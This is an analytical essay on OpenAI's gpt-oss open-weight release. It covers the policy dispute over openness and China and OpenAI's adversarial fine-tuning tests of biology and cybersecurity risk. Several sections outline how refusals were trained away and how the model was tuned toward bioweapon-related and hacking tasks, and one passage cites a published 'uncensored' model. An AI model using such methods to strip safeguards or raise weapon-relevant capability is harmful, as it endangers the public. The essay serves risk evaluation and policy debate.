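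Nathan Lambert, who helps design the open OLMo models, also made the case on safety grounds. In *gpt-oss*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argued that the fears OpenAI's leaders had expressed about open models in 2023 were overblown. Meta and Chinese companies had released open models anyway, and the marginal risks had proved less extreme than many people expected. He made an exception for models that handle images and other media, which he considered far riskier. His inference is reasonable for text models about as capable as those already released. It is less reliable for more capable ones, because several years could also have passed without a disaster if models were not yet good enough to cause one.

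Lambert gave OpenAI a very strong grade overall, but noted that it had left out the training data and code, a full technical report and the base models. A base model is the model after the first and longest phase of training, before the developer teaches it to reason step by step, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Researchers want base models so that they can apply their own later training and see what each stage does. With only the finished model, they have to build on OpenAI's choices. Lambert thought the most useful models for researchers were small base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters that use every weight for every token. The two gpt-oss models are large by that standard, use only some of their weights for each token, and are awkwardly compressed.

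This is an old argument about software applied to AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires a program's source code to come in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it. Nobody had a clear idea of what that form was for an AI system, as the organisation explains in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. The definition it eventually adopted asks for the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. gpt-oss doesn't meet it. *GPT OSS*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, has nothing under training data or training code, and notes that the Apache licence covers only the weights. (It does list base-model weights as available, but the link leads to the same files as the finished model.)

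Lambert disliked the name because "oss" is the common abbreviation for open-source software. He thought it would confuse people and help OpenAI's marketing, because the real audience was businesses that want to try "an open source AI model". The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* avoids the dispute over the label by treating openness as a spectrum. That is more accurate, but it doesn't settle how far along the spectrum a company should go.

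Advocates of openness and advocates of caution take opposite positions on how easy the models should be to modify. Lambert urged OpenAI to "embrace more risk" by making its models easier to modify, and asked whether being able to train away the refusals might be a feature. But changes that make a model easier to adapt for a hospital would probably help attackers too. The two camps partly agree on disclosure. Publishing thresholds or describing the training data would satisfy some critics on both sides without making the weights more dangerous.

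### Democratic AI rails

OpenAI ended its announcement with the political argument that broad access to capable open-weight models made in the United States "helps expand democratic AI rails", meaning the infrastructure on which others build their products. The worry was that more and more of this infrastructure came from China.

The White House had said much the same thirteen days before the release, in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for "leading open models founded on American values". Like OpenAI's executives, it cites flexibility and privacy, and it adds that academics need open models for rigorous experiments. It also says these models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It lets developers decide whether to release their models. Open Source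 Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* lists the plan's practical support, mainly more computing power for academics and start-ups, and meetings to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. The plan also notes that academic research often relies on access to training data, which OpenAI did not provide.

*Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the American think tank R Street, called open models "national security imperatives" and said the need became urgent with the release of DeepSeek R1. Lambert explained that developers came to depend on Alibaba's Qwen models because Alibaba released them often and in convenient sizes. Developers had built their tools and expertise around Qwen, so few would switch immediately just because OpenAI had released a good model.

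This was one reason Lambert wanted many more American releases. An ecosystem that relied on gpt-oss would be vulnerable if OpenAI lost interest, as one that relied on Meta's Llama had been. Qwen users ran the same risk with Alibaba, but half a dozen other Chinese companies were publishing strong models, and releasing them had become normal in China. Shortly before gpt-oss came out, Lambert had helped launch the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, because every other group calling for them had a higher priority. He evidently counted OpenAI among these groups, since he wrote that the company "tends to only act when it serves them directly".

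The argument is weaker because the weights are open. Alibaba has no more control over downloaded copies than OpenAI has, so a developer who builds on Qwen depends on China only for future versions. Developers can also alter a model's values. Wallace and colleagues mention that the American search company Perplexity had already published an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek R1. Anyone can remove American values from gpt-oss in the same way, although a model's default answers still matter because few developers will go to that trouble.

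Mowshowitz thought the strategic argument was backwards. He worried about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought of its hosted reasoning models, but gpt-oss shows them in full, and the licence lets anyone use them. Dylan Patel had observed that OpenAI avoided giving away secrets by using a standard architecture, but Mowshowitz believed the valuable secrets were in the data and training methods, which a rival might partly reconstruct from the model's reasoning. He predicted that Chinese companies would copy what they could, narrow the gap and then be cited as proof that American export controls had failed. He called the release a "huge mistake", even leaving aside the risk of malicious use.

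He saw one good counterargument, that nobody would bother to copy gpt-oss if it wasn't good enough. This would answer his objection but undermine OpenAI's own case, because a model too weak to copy is unlikely to become the foundation of anyone's industry. He also considered a middle possibility, that gpt-oss might be excellent in a few areas worth distilling, such as mathematics, but too limited elsewhere for wide use.

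Some officials also worried about helping China, and Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected for that reason. America's allies had a different doubt. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, criticized the plan overall but suggested that American open-source AI might be an opportunity for middle powers like the UK. A government that runs the weights on its own machines depends less on both the US and China.

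### Where the views part

Greenblatt and Mowshowitz both take the danger of misuse seriously, and both give OpenAI credit for its testing. Yet Greenblatt tentatively supports the release because he values the safety research it allows, and Mowshowitz opposes it mainly because of China. Knowing how dangerous someone thinks gpt-oss is doesn't tell you whether they think OpenAI should have published it. Several separate disagreements are involved, and evidence could in principle settle these:

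- whether an attacker with more time, better data or later methods could make gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI managed to;
- whether scores on written biology tests predict what an amateur could do in a laboratory;
- how much gpt-oss added to the open models that already existed, counting its low cost and small size as well as its scores;
- how much useful work the missing data, code and base models prevent;
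- whether developers around the world adopted gpt-oss, and whether Chinese companies learned more from it than American ones gained.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same facts. One is how sure a developer must be before it does something it can't undo. OpenAI and its critics also differ on whether other companies' releases lower the standard OpenAI should meet, or whether a fixed limit should apply however reckless its competitors are. Greenblatt's estimate raises the question of whether anyone may accept deaths from misuse now for the sake of research that might prevent more deaths later, and even if someone may, it is far from obvious that OpenAI should be the one to do so.

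## How OpenAI tested the model for misuse before release

OpenAI reported its safety tests in two documents, the model card and the paper on malicious fine-tuning. Together they support an argument with four premises:

1. As released, gpt-oss-120b is below High capability in all three Tracked Categories.
2. It stays below High in biology and cybersecurity even after a skilled attacker has fine-tuned it for misuse.
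3. Releasing it adds little to the biological capabilities of the open models that people can already download.
4. A model that meets these conditions is safe enough to release.

The conclusion is that OpenAI could acceptably release gpt-oss.

The claim about the released model adds the least to the argument, since anyone who has the weights can change them. OpenAI put most of its effort into supporting the claim about the altered model. The comparison with other open models, which OpenAI made only for biology, concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible. The last premise is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no test could establish.

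Wallace and colleagues first wrote only that their findings "contributed to our decision", without claiming to have settled the matter. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they replaced that remark with a statement that the results had led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited. Outsiders can dispute that claim using evidence about harm, but they have no way to check how OpenAI made its decision.

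### An attacker with money and skill

The attacker in OpenAI's threat model has technical skill, a large computing budget and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and can collect specialised training data, but couldn't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The attacker's budget, seven figures in US dollars, is on the scale of what it might cost to train gpt-oss-120b itself. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours to train that model, which would cost about $4 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A company that could build a similar model therefore probably differs from this attacker more in its expertise, its data and the many experiments it runs beforehand than in its ability to pay for the final training run.

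OpenAI also simulated an attacker who had the company's own methods, though few criminals have anything comparable. The researchers used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its o-series reasoning models, and they ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout.

High capability in biology is about helping novices, but testing with a skilled attacker is still relevant because a skilled group could alter the model and release the new weights, which novices could then use without knowing how they were made. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, and they treated their results as an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

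OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger model in this way. For gpt-oss-20b, the argument relies on the smaller model being less capable.

### Two kinds of fine-tuning

The first kind of training removes refusals. OpenAI gave the model unsafe requests and rewarded it for complying. Afterwards the model refused almost no such requests, and Wallace and colleagues found that this kind of training could leave its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA intact.

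The second kind of fine-tuning is meant to make the model better at a dangerous subject. For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats while giving it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code. The researchers noted that training a model for ordinary science or security work could also make it more dangerous, even if no one intended harm. They published only an outline of their procedure, to avoid helping attackers, and kept the altered weights private.

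OpenAI could then compare three versions of gpt-oss-120b: the normal one, one that no longer refused, and one that it had also trained in biology or cybersecurity. If a score rises when the refusals are removed, the model already had the ability, but if it rises only after the extra training, the training probably added something.

### o3 and human experts as yardsticks

OpenAI mainly compared the altered models with o3. It had already decided that o3 was below High, so a model that does no better than o3 should be below High too. This inference is sound if the tests measure the relevant abilities and the earlier decision about o3 was right.

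In biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. In cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

Scoring below o3 is less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity. METR (2025) described o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold and noted that it had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so METR thought a model's score on that test might be especially important to its classification. A biology model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore be only slightly below High. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considered even its best released models well below the threshold, which leaves more room for error.

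OpenAI also compared the models with human experts where it could. It would be unsafe to have a novice try to make a pathogen with a model's help, so most of the biology tests are proxy evaluations, which are harmless tests that measure that dangerous ability indirectly.

| Test | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against humans | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 54% for strong experts, 42% for the median expert | Below both | Below |
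| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two | One point above in the paper, below in the model card |
| Long-form questions | About 20% | Above | Below |
| SecureBio's four tests | 22% on the original virology test | No direct comparison | Similar on average |
| Professional hacking challenges | None | No direct comparison | Three points below |
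| Cyber range | None | No direct comparison | Both scored zero unaided |

Small differences between the paper's scores and the model card's are to be expected, because Wallace and colleagues tested the near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, while the card gives results for the released version.

### Finding what went wrong in an experiment

A protocol is a set of written instructions for a laboratory procedure. Each ProtocolQA question gives the model a common published protocol with a serious error added, along with a description of what happened when someone followed it. The model has to explain how to fix the problem. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the original questions as multiple choice. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them as short-answer questions, which makes guessing much harder.

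OpenAI gave the same test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%. No model reached it, so the best, o3, solved fewer than about 45 of the 108 problems. OpenAI also reported a higher human score of 54% in the model card and called it the consensus expert baseline, while Wallace and colleagues called it the 80th percentile.

One weakness of ProtocolQA is that its protocols are available online, so a model with a browser could look up the correct version. OpenAI blocked the relevant sites, used an automated classifier to flag suspicious searches, and had people check every flagged case. These measures would not help if a model had already seen the protocols in training.

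OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench partly to avoid this problem. The company asked biologists with PhDs to write down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about experiments that failed because someone performed a step wrongly, such as homogenising a tissue badly. The errors involve tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down.

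The experts submitted more than 100 protocols, of which OpenAI kept 52. Twelve experts then took a test with one question per protocol. OpenAI set the threshold at the experts' 80th percentile score, 36.4%, or about 19 of the 52 questions. No model passed it, and o3 again scored highest.

This is better evidence than ProtocolQA because no model could have memorised the answers, but the test has only 52 questions. If a model got 30% right, the margin of error would be roughly 12 points either way, assuming the questions are independent, so a single run could not confidently place it below the human bar of 36.4%. That bar is also uncertain because it depends on the third- or fourth-best performance among only twelve people. The models fell short on two separate tests of the same skill, which is more persuasive than this result alone.

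### Knowledge that experts carry in their heads

The tacit knowledge test uses multiple-choice questions about all five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release. OpenAI developed it with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents, and never published the questions. To answer some of them, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Others have answers that only someone who has tried the procedure is likely to know.

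The result here depends on the human baseline. The consensus score of 80% uses the experts' most popular answer to each question. A group usually does better this way than its members do alone, because their mistakes tend to differ and get outvoted. An individual at the 80th percentile scored 63%. According to OpenAI, every model it tested beat that individual score, but none beat the consensus.

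Wallace and colleagues gave only the 80% figure for this test, so someone who read only their paper would conclude the models were below expert level. METR presumably used the lower figure when it counted three tests on which o3 beat the experts, since o3 did not reach 80% either. The lower figure seems more relevant to misuse, because an amateur who would otherwise ask one knowledgeable person for help would, on this evidence, get at least as many right answers from the model.

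The documents also disagree about the top score on this test. Wallace and colleagues reported that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, and this was the only one of their own biology tests on which it did better. OpenAI ranked o3 first in the model card. Differences between the two versions of gpt-oss may be enough to explain such a small gap, and neither result shows an appreciable difference in knowledge between gpt-oss and o3.

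OpenAI tried to raise the score further by having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer, as with the human consensus, but this made no difference. Perhaps the copies had the same gaps in their knowledge and so made the same mistakes, which voting could not correct.

The long-form questions cover the same five stages but ask for detailed written answers. Another language model graded the answers against rubrics that OpenAI and Gryphon had written. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20% but below o3.

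This result is the least reassuring, because the questions are closer than the others to what an attacker would ask. OpenAI acknowledged that the helpful-only versions of gpt-oss, like the other models it tested, seemed able to put together relevant information about every stage. The low human score is harder to interpret, because the experts may have known more than they wrote down, or the rubrics may have favored the thorough answers that a language model with a browser produces easily.

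### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio contributed four of its own tests. One covers the knowledge needed to work with particular dangerous pathogens, another covers the basic methods of molecular biology, and a third has 70 open questions on expertise that very few specialists have. None of these three is public. SecureBio has described them as attempts to measure abilities that matter for real misuse, not just textbook knowledge.

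The best known is the fourth, the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions, written with the help of 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Each question describes a laboratory problem and asks which statements about it are correct. Many include images, which gpt-oss can't read, so the researchers used 101 questions that work as text alone.

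On average across the four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3. But Wallace and colleagues wrote in the paper's abstract that it "underperforms" o3, which fairly describes the results of OpenAI's own biology tests but not SecureBio's. Besides running question sets, SecureBio gave the model longer design problems and tasks to carry out as an agent, and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI summarised the overall assessment as finding the altered gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

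Being level with o3 was no small thing in virology. On the full test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. When the developers compared it directly with individual experts, o3 beat 94% of them. These figures include questions with images and so don't carry over exactly to the 101 that gpt-oss answered. (The model card has a virology test as well, an older version with 350 questions and a human average of 40%. All the models beat that average, and o3 scored highest.)

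o3 could troubleshoot virology problems on written tests better than most virologists, but OpenAI still placed it below High. This is consistent if written tests greatly overstate the practical help a novice would get, or if a novice would get stuck on the errors that ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench cover. If neither is true, similarity to o3 is not very reassuring.

The comparison with experts has since become much less useful for distinguishing the strongest models. When SecureBio launched a public dashboard of its results, it said that frontier models had surpassed human-expert baselines. It has kept using the tests. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it ran three of the four on a later hosted OpenAI model, including a version without refusals.

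### Hacking contests and repeated attempts

To test cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text, the "flag". The challenges include attacking websites, cracking codes and working out what unfamiliar programs do. OpenAI's in-house expert sorted them into high school, collegiate and professional levels. The researchers trained gpt-oss on the easier ones and kept the professional set for the final test.

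OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, though it expected that a security professional could solve most of the challenges. It did not treat a good result as proof of High capability. A poor result would be more informative, because a model that can't solve these contained puzzles almost certainly lacks skills it would need for a real attack.

OpenAI had the model try each challenge 16 times and reported a measure called pass@12, an estimate of the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The general measure is pass@k. If a model has made *n* attempts and *c* of them succeeded, the usual formula is:

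pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* all failed, and subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one succeeded.

If the model solves a challenge once in 16 attempts, there are C(15, 12) = 455 ways to pick twelve failures and C(16, 12) = 1,820 ways to pick any twelve attempts. The chance of picking only failures is 455/1,820 = 0.25, so pass@12 is 0.75. This matches the 12 in 16 chance that the one success is among the twelve. With two successes, pass@12 rises to 0.95. The overall test score is the average pass@12 across all challenges.

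A model can therefore score 75% on a challenge that it fails in 15 of 16 attempts. This scoring is generous, but it suits estimates of danger because an attacker often needs to succeed only once.

On the professional set, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reported that it scored three percentage points below o3, a gap too small to show that gpt-oss was less capable at hacking. OpenAI's stronger argument is that o3 itself was well below the High threshold.

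The researchers then asked how far persistence could take the model. They fitted a curve to its results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

In this formula, *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α (alpha) accounts for similarity between attempts. Attempts are independent when α is 1, and each retry adds less when α is lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same problem. Wallace and colleagues used this curve to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

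They called the estimate naive, and it depends on the shape of the curve. The formula assumes that the model would solve every challenge given enough attempts. If it can't solve some of them, it might never reach 75%, however many attempts it makes. Reaching 50% would take far fewer attempts by the same formula, 184 if they are independent and 92 if α is 0.5.

Needing 367 attempts might not stop an attacker who is looking for flaws in open-source code, because they can run the attempts privately on their own machines. Wallace and colleagues conceded that this might be feasible for a well-resourced group. Someone trying to break into a live system would probably set off alarms long before the last attempt.

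### The cyber range

OpenAI's cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to plan and carry out a complete operation, finding one weakness after another and using each to reach the next. A capture-the-flag challenge, by contrast, usually involves one target. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each of five scenarios, four of them easy and one, involving an online shop, of medium difficulty.

Neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any scenario without help. The researchers expected a security professional to solve all of them, and said the networks in them were less complex than those of real companies. This is fairly good evidence that the models of the time couldn't run a whole attack by themselves. But because they all scored zero, the test can't show whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss any closer to being able to.

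The documents contradict each other about how well the models did when OpenAI gave them hints in the form of a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues wrote that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one had some success with them. OpenAI stated in both the model card and its web version that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". Even if the release version of gpt-oss did worse than the near-final one, that wouldn't explain why other models failed too. The discrepancy matters somewhat for judging the risk from an attacker who can supply the plan and needs the model only to carry it out, but it doesn't affect the finding about fully automated attacks.

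### Why training helped in biology and barely in cybersecurity

Fine-tuning substantially raised gpt-oss's scores on many of the biology tests, but Wallace and colleagues traced most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and getting better at using the browser. The effect of removing refusals was clearest on the long-form questions, where the score rose from zero to above the expert baseline. Much of that gain came from answers the model could already have given. Browsing helped because many of the questions depend on obscure facts, which a model can find online even if it never learned them. Fine-tuning did less to improve the model's ability to find errors in a protocol, which depends more on judgement and experience.

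Neither removing refusals nor adding web browsing helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking challenges. Web searches were unlikely to help because OpenAI had blocked the sites with solutions and most of the challenges require problem-solving. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

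Most of the failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks and had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, dropped promising ideas too early or guessed at the flag. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks before the experiment began, and more practice on security puzzles did little to correct these weaknesses.

The researchers also tried other methods in cybersecurity. They trained the model to imitate successful solutions from a stronger model, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points. These results make it less likely that the poor result came from one badly chosen technique. They also suggest that the danger would grow mainly through general improvements in how models handle long tasks, which developers constantly work on for commercial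 reasons.

### Self-improvement

OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third Tracked Category. Wallace and colleagues reasoned that the model was not close to High and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to help much, because its original training already included many software and research tasks. The cybersecurity experiment gives the second reason some support, since extra training achieved little there in similar circumstances, but OpenAI did not test whether the same was true for self-improvement.

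OpenAI tested the model as it stood on three benchmarks. The first requires fixing real problems in existing software, the second reproducing changes that OpenAI's engineers had made to the company's code, and the third replicating published AI research from scratch. gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's hosted models, o3 and o4-mini, on the first and scored two points below o4-mini on the second. OpenAI reported that the two hosted models remained the best across all three.

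This category may also be less pressing for an open release, because its High threshold depends on how much a model would help OpenAI's own researchers, who already had stronger models than gpt-oss.

### The Safety Advisory Group's finding

The Safety Advisory Group found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b stayed below High capability. The evidence for this is fairly broad in cybersecurity, where the model failed every unaided cyber range scenario, several methods of improving it achieved little, and even o3 was well short of the threshold. The evidence in biology is narrower. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss outscored experts on the long-form questions, beat a strong individual expert on tacit knowledge and matched o3 on SecureBio's tests. It fell clearly short of human experts only on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which both test whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed.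 OpenAI also identified complex protocol debugging as the area where the model did not meet its indicative thresholds.

One recommendation from outside reviewers was to stop using ProtocolQA for the thresholds, because it reflects real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because, OpenAI said, no other test provided the same safety signal. The company had a good reason to want such a test, since a person who can't work out why an experiment failed is unlikely to finish a weapon. But OpenAI's conclusion about biology therefore depends heavily on one skill, which it measured with 160 questions. Although the finding covers chemical risk too, all five evaluations OpenAI listed for that category were about biology.

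## Did the tests find the worst case?

OpenAI's experiment could establish a minimum for how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, but not a maximum. Wallace and colleagues wrote that they wanted to understand "the ceiling for adversarial misuse", but the score a team gets by fine-tuning a model shows only that others with the same means can get it too. OpenAI conceded in the model card that its results on the hacking challenges were probably "lower bounds on model capability".

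The claim that gpt-oss stays below High in an attacker's hands therefore also depends on the assumptions that OpenAI came close to the best a realistic attacker could do and that its tests track how much the model would help someone trying to cause harm.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI had outside reviewers from METR and SecureBio, along with the computer scientist Daniel Kang, look over its method before it applied the procedure to gpt-oss. Kang has co-written several studies of how language models exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and of the tools around the model, and an hour-long Q&A with the researchers.

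OpenAI and METR have both published counts of what came of the advice:

| | Recommendations | Acted on | Marked urgent | Urgent and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, as OpenAI counts | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| METR alone, as METR counts | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5, and one in part |

The figures are slightly inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions, or one reviewer may have marked as urgent something that METR had not. METR also wrote that OpenAI's model card listed nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, one more than in METR's own table. The extra one is most likely METR's request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR considered only partly addressed.

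Some of the advice clearly improved the tests. METR had asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version turned out to have erred on the safe side by overestimating the models' performance. OpenAI fixed it and ran every model again. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on more examples of faulty protocols, added TroubleshootingBench and ran the latest version of SecureBio's virology test. The two tests that OpenAI's conclusion about biology mainly relies on therefore took their final form during the review.

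OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to run every test with best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces several answers and a person or program picks the best. OpenAI replied that it had already tried this in places and expected little from doing it everywhere. That is reasonable for cybersecurity, where no such technique added more than four points. In biology, the paper reports this kind of result only for the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench require written answers, and gpt-oss fell clearly short of the experts on both, so choosing well among several attempts could have raised its scores more there.

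Another recommendation apparently concerned attackers who use two models. They could put innocent-looking questions to a powerful hosted model and use gpt-oss only for the questions it refuses. A reviewer proposed calculating a combined score for closed and open models. OpenAI replied that closed models already respond to nearly all of its biology tests, since most are harmless proxies, so a combined score would reveal little about real malicious tasks. This is a good reason not to calculate the score, but the danger of attackers combining models remains unmeasured.

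The remaining refusal was about dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds. METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent requests, so the three that OpenAI refused presumably came from SecureBio or Kang. OpenAI also told METR why it had not adopted some of METR's less urgent recommendations, but the model card gives reasons only for refusing the three urgent requests. METR counted eight less urgent recommendations, of which four proposed additional evaluations and two concerned ways of bringing out the model's abilities.

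The narrow scope of METR's review probably limited it more than the nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's right to approve METR's text did. Recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, rely on data OpenAI could obtain, and be feasible within 14 business days, a deadline that doesn't apply to an attacker who has downloaded the weights. METR also described a case outside the threat model. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate purposes and publish the new weights, which someone with bad intentions could then develop further.

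OpenAI wrote that it had engaged the experts to "review and validate" its methodology. By its own account, METR commented on the method and on what OpenAI did with its advice, but did not say whether gpt-oss is below the High capability threshold.

### Thresholds that outsiders can't check

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds for High capability in biology. METR had wanted to know, for example, which expert scores a model would have to beat.

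OpenAI gave its indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench in the model card, but outsiders don't know its rule for combining the tests. Its treatment of o3 suggests what the rule might be. OpenAI classified o3 as below High even though it had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the company can't have been using a simple majority. ProtocolQA seems to have worked almost as a veto, which is why METR devoted several of its recommendations to that test.

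A veto can make sense if a novice can't get the missing skill elsewhere, for instance from a friend who has worked in a laboratory. But it also makes the classification sensitive to small changes in a single test. Suppose a new training method raised a model's score on ProtocolQA by fifteen points and changed nothing else. Under a veto, the model might go from clearly below High to above it, while if all the tests were averaged, its average would hardly change.

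gpt-oss faced a second obstacle because it also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, as did o3. But without knowing the rule, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much better than OpenAI an attacker would have to do to prove the company's conclusion wrong. That margin matters a lot because OpenAI can't take the weights back.

### How hard OpenAI tried

Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons they might have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was small and had gaps. For cybersecurity they used 264 hacking challenges, which covered cryptography well but included no real-world zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about). For biology they combined public question sets with internal ones. They also had o3 insert mistakes into laboratory protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

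This last method produces many exercises with known answers, and the researchers used it to train the skill on which gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts, but the model still didn't catch up. Fine-tuning may be a poor way to teach this skill. Alternatively, mistakes invented by a language model may be poor practice for the ones people make in the lab, in which case better data would have helped. Only the first explanation is reassuring, and the experiment can't show which is correct.

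The tools were also simple. gpt-oss had a browser or a command line, but no surrounding program to keep track of a long task or divide it among several copies of the model. Wallace and colleagues cited earlier work in which such programs improved results. This gap is serious because they blamed most of the cybersecurity failures on poor handling of long tasks rather than ignorance of hacking. They did let the model choose among several possible next steps, with little benefit, but that is a modest aid compared with a program that manages the whole task.

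The researchers also did no further pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns most of its facts from text. They thought many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might produce gains beyond those from reinforcement learning.

The attacker OpenAI imagined could have paid for a good deal of further training. Even a budget of only $1 million, at a high rental price of $4.76 per H100-hour, would buy 210,000 hours, a tenth of the original training run. The full run would have cost about $10 million at that price. OpenAI trained the model on trillions of tokens, so a tenth of the run would be enough for at least 200 billion more.

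The experiment left out extra training that OpenAI's own hypothetical attacker could afford. At the reviewers' request, the company clarified its assumptions about attackers with fewer resources, but it left cost estimates for later. Besides money, an attacker would need enough relevant text, and the extra training would have to teach the model something it doesn't already know.

### Would restoring the biology text help?

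OpenAI removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To look for the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same cut. They trained both models not to refuse, using the same data, and tested them on biology. The two are about equally good at mathematics and general science, so gpt-oss should have trailed in biology if the cut had done much, but it didn't. The researchers suggested that attackers might therefore find no easy gains in training gpt-oss on more biology text.

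This is weak evidence, because other differences between gpt-oss and o4-mini could have hidden an effect. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with all the biology data and once with half, but each run would cost millions for a model of this size. The comparison also covers only the halved datasets, not the documents that the filters removed outright. If halving the data made no difference, an attacker would gain little by restoring it, but OpenAI's decision to halve it also gave no protection.

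O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller, controlled experiment, published as *Deep Ignorance* in the same month as gpt-oss. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same design and amount of text, but for some models they removed documents that a filter had flagged as related to biological threats. The stricter filter dropped any document containing two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. On a test of threat-related biology, the filtered models scored at chance level when they could not compare the answer options, and their general abilities did not suffer.

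The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to relearning throughout fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues, which ran for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

OpenAI halved some of its biology data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject. That difference could explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether removing data has any effect. Similarly, a student who reads half as many virology textbooks may do about as well in the exam, but one who has read none will do badly and take a long time to catch up. OpenAI's filters for GPT-4o might have removed nearly as much as O'Brien and colleagues did, but the company hasn't disclosed enough to tell. O'Brien and colleagues noted that none of the leading developers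 who mention such filtering, including OpenAI, give precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

Their attack was also small. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could pay for several thousand times as much computing. That attacker would run out of text long before running out of computing, because the researchers' whole collection was about 150 million tokens and they went through it twice. An attacker with a large budget would have to find or write much more text, which takes expertise.

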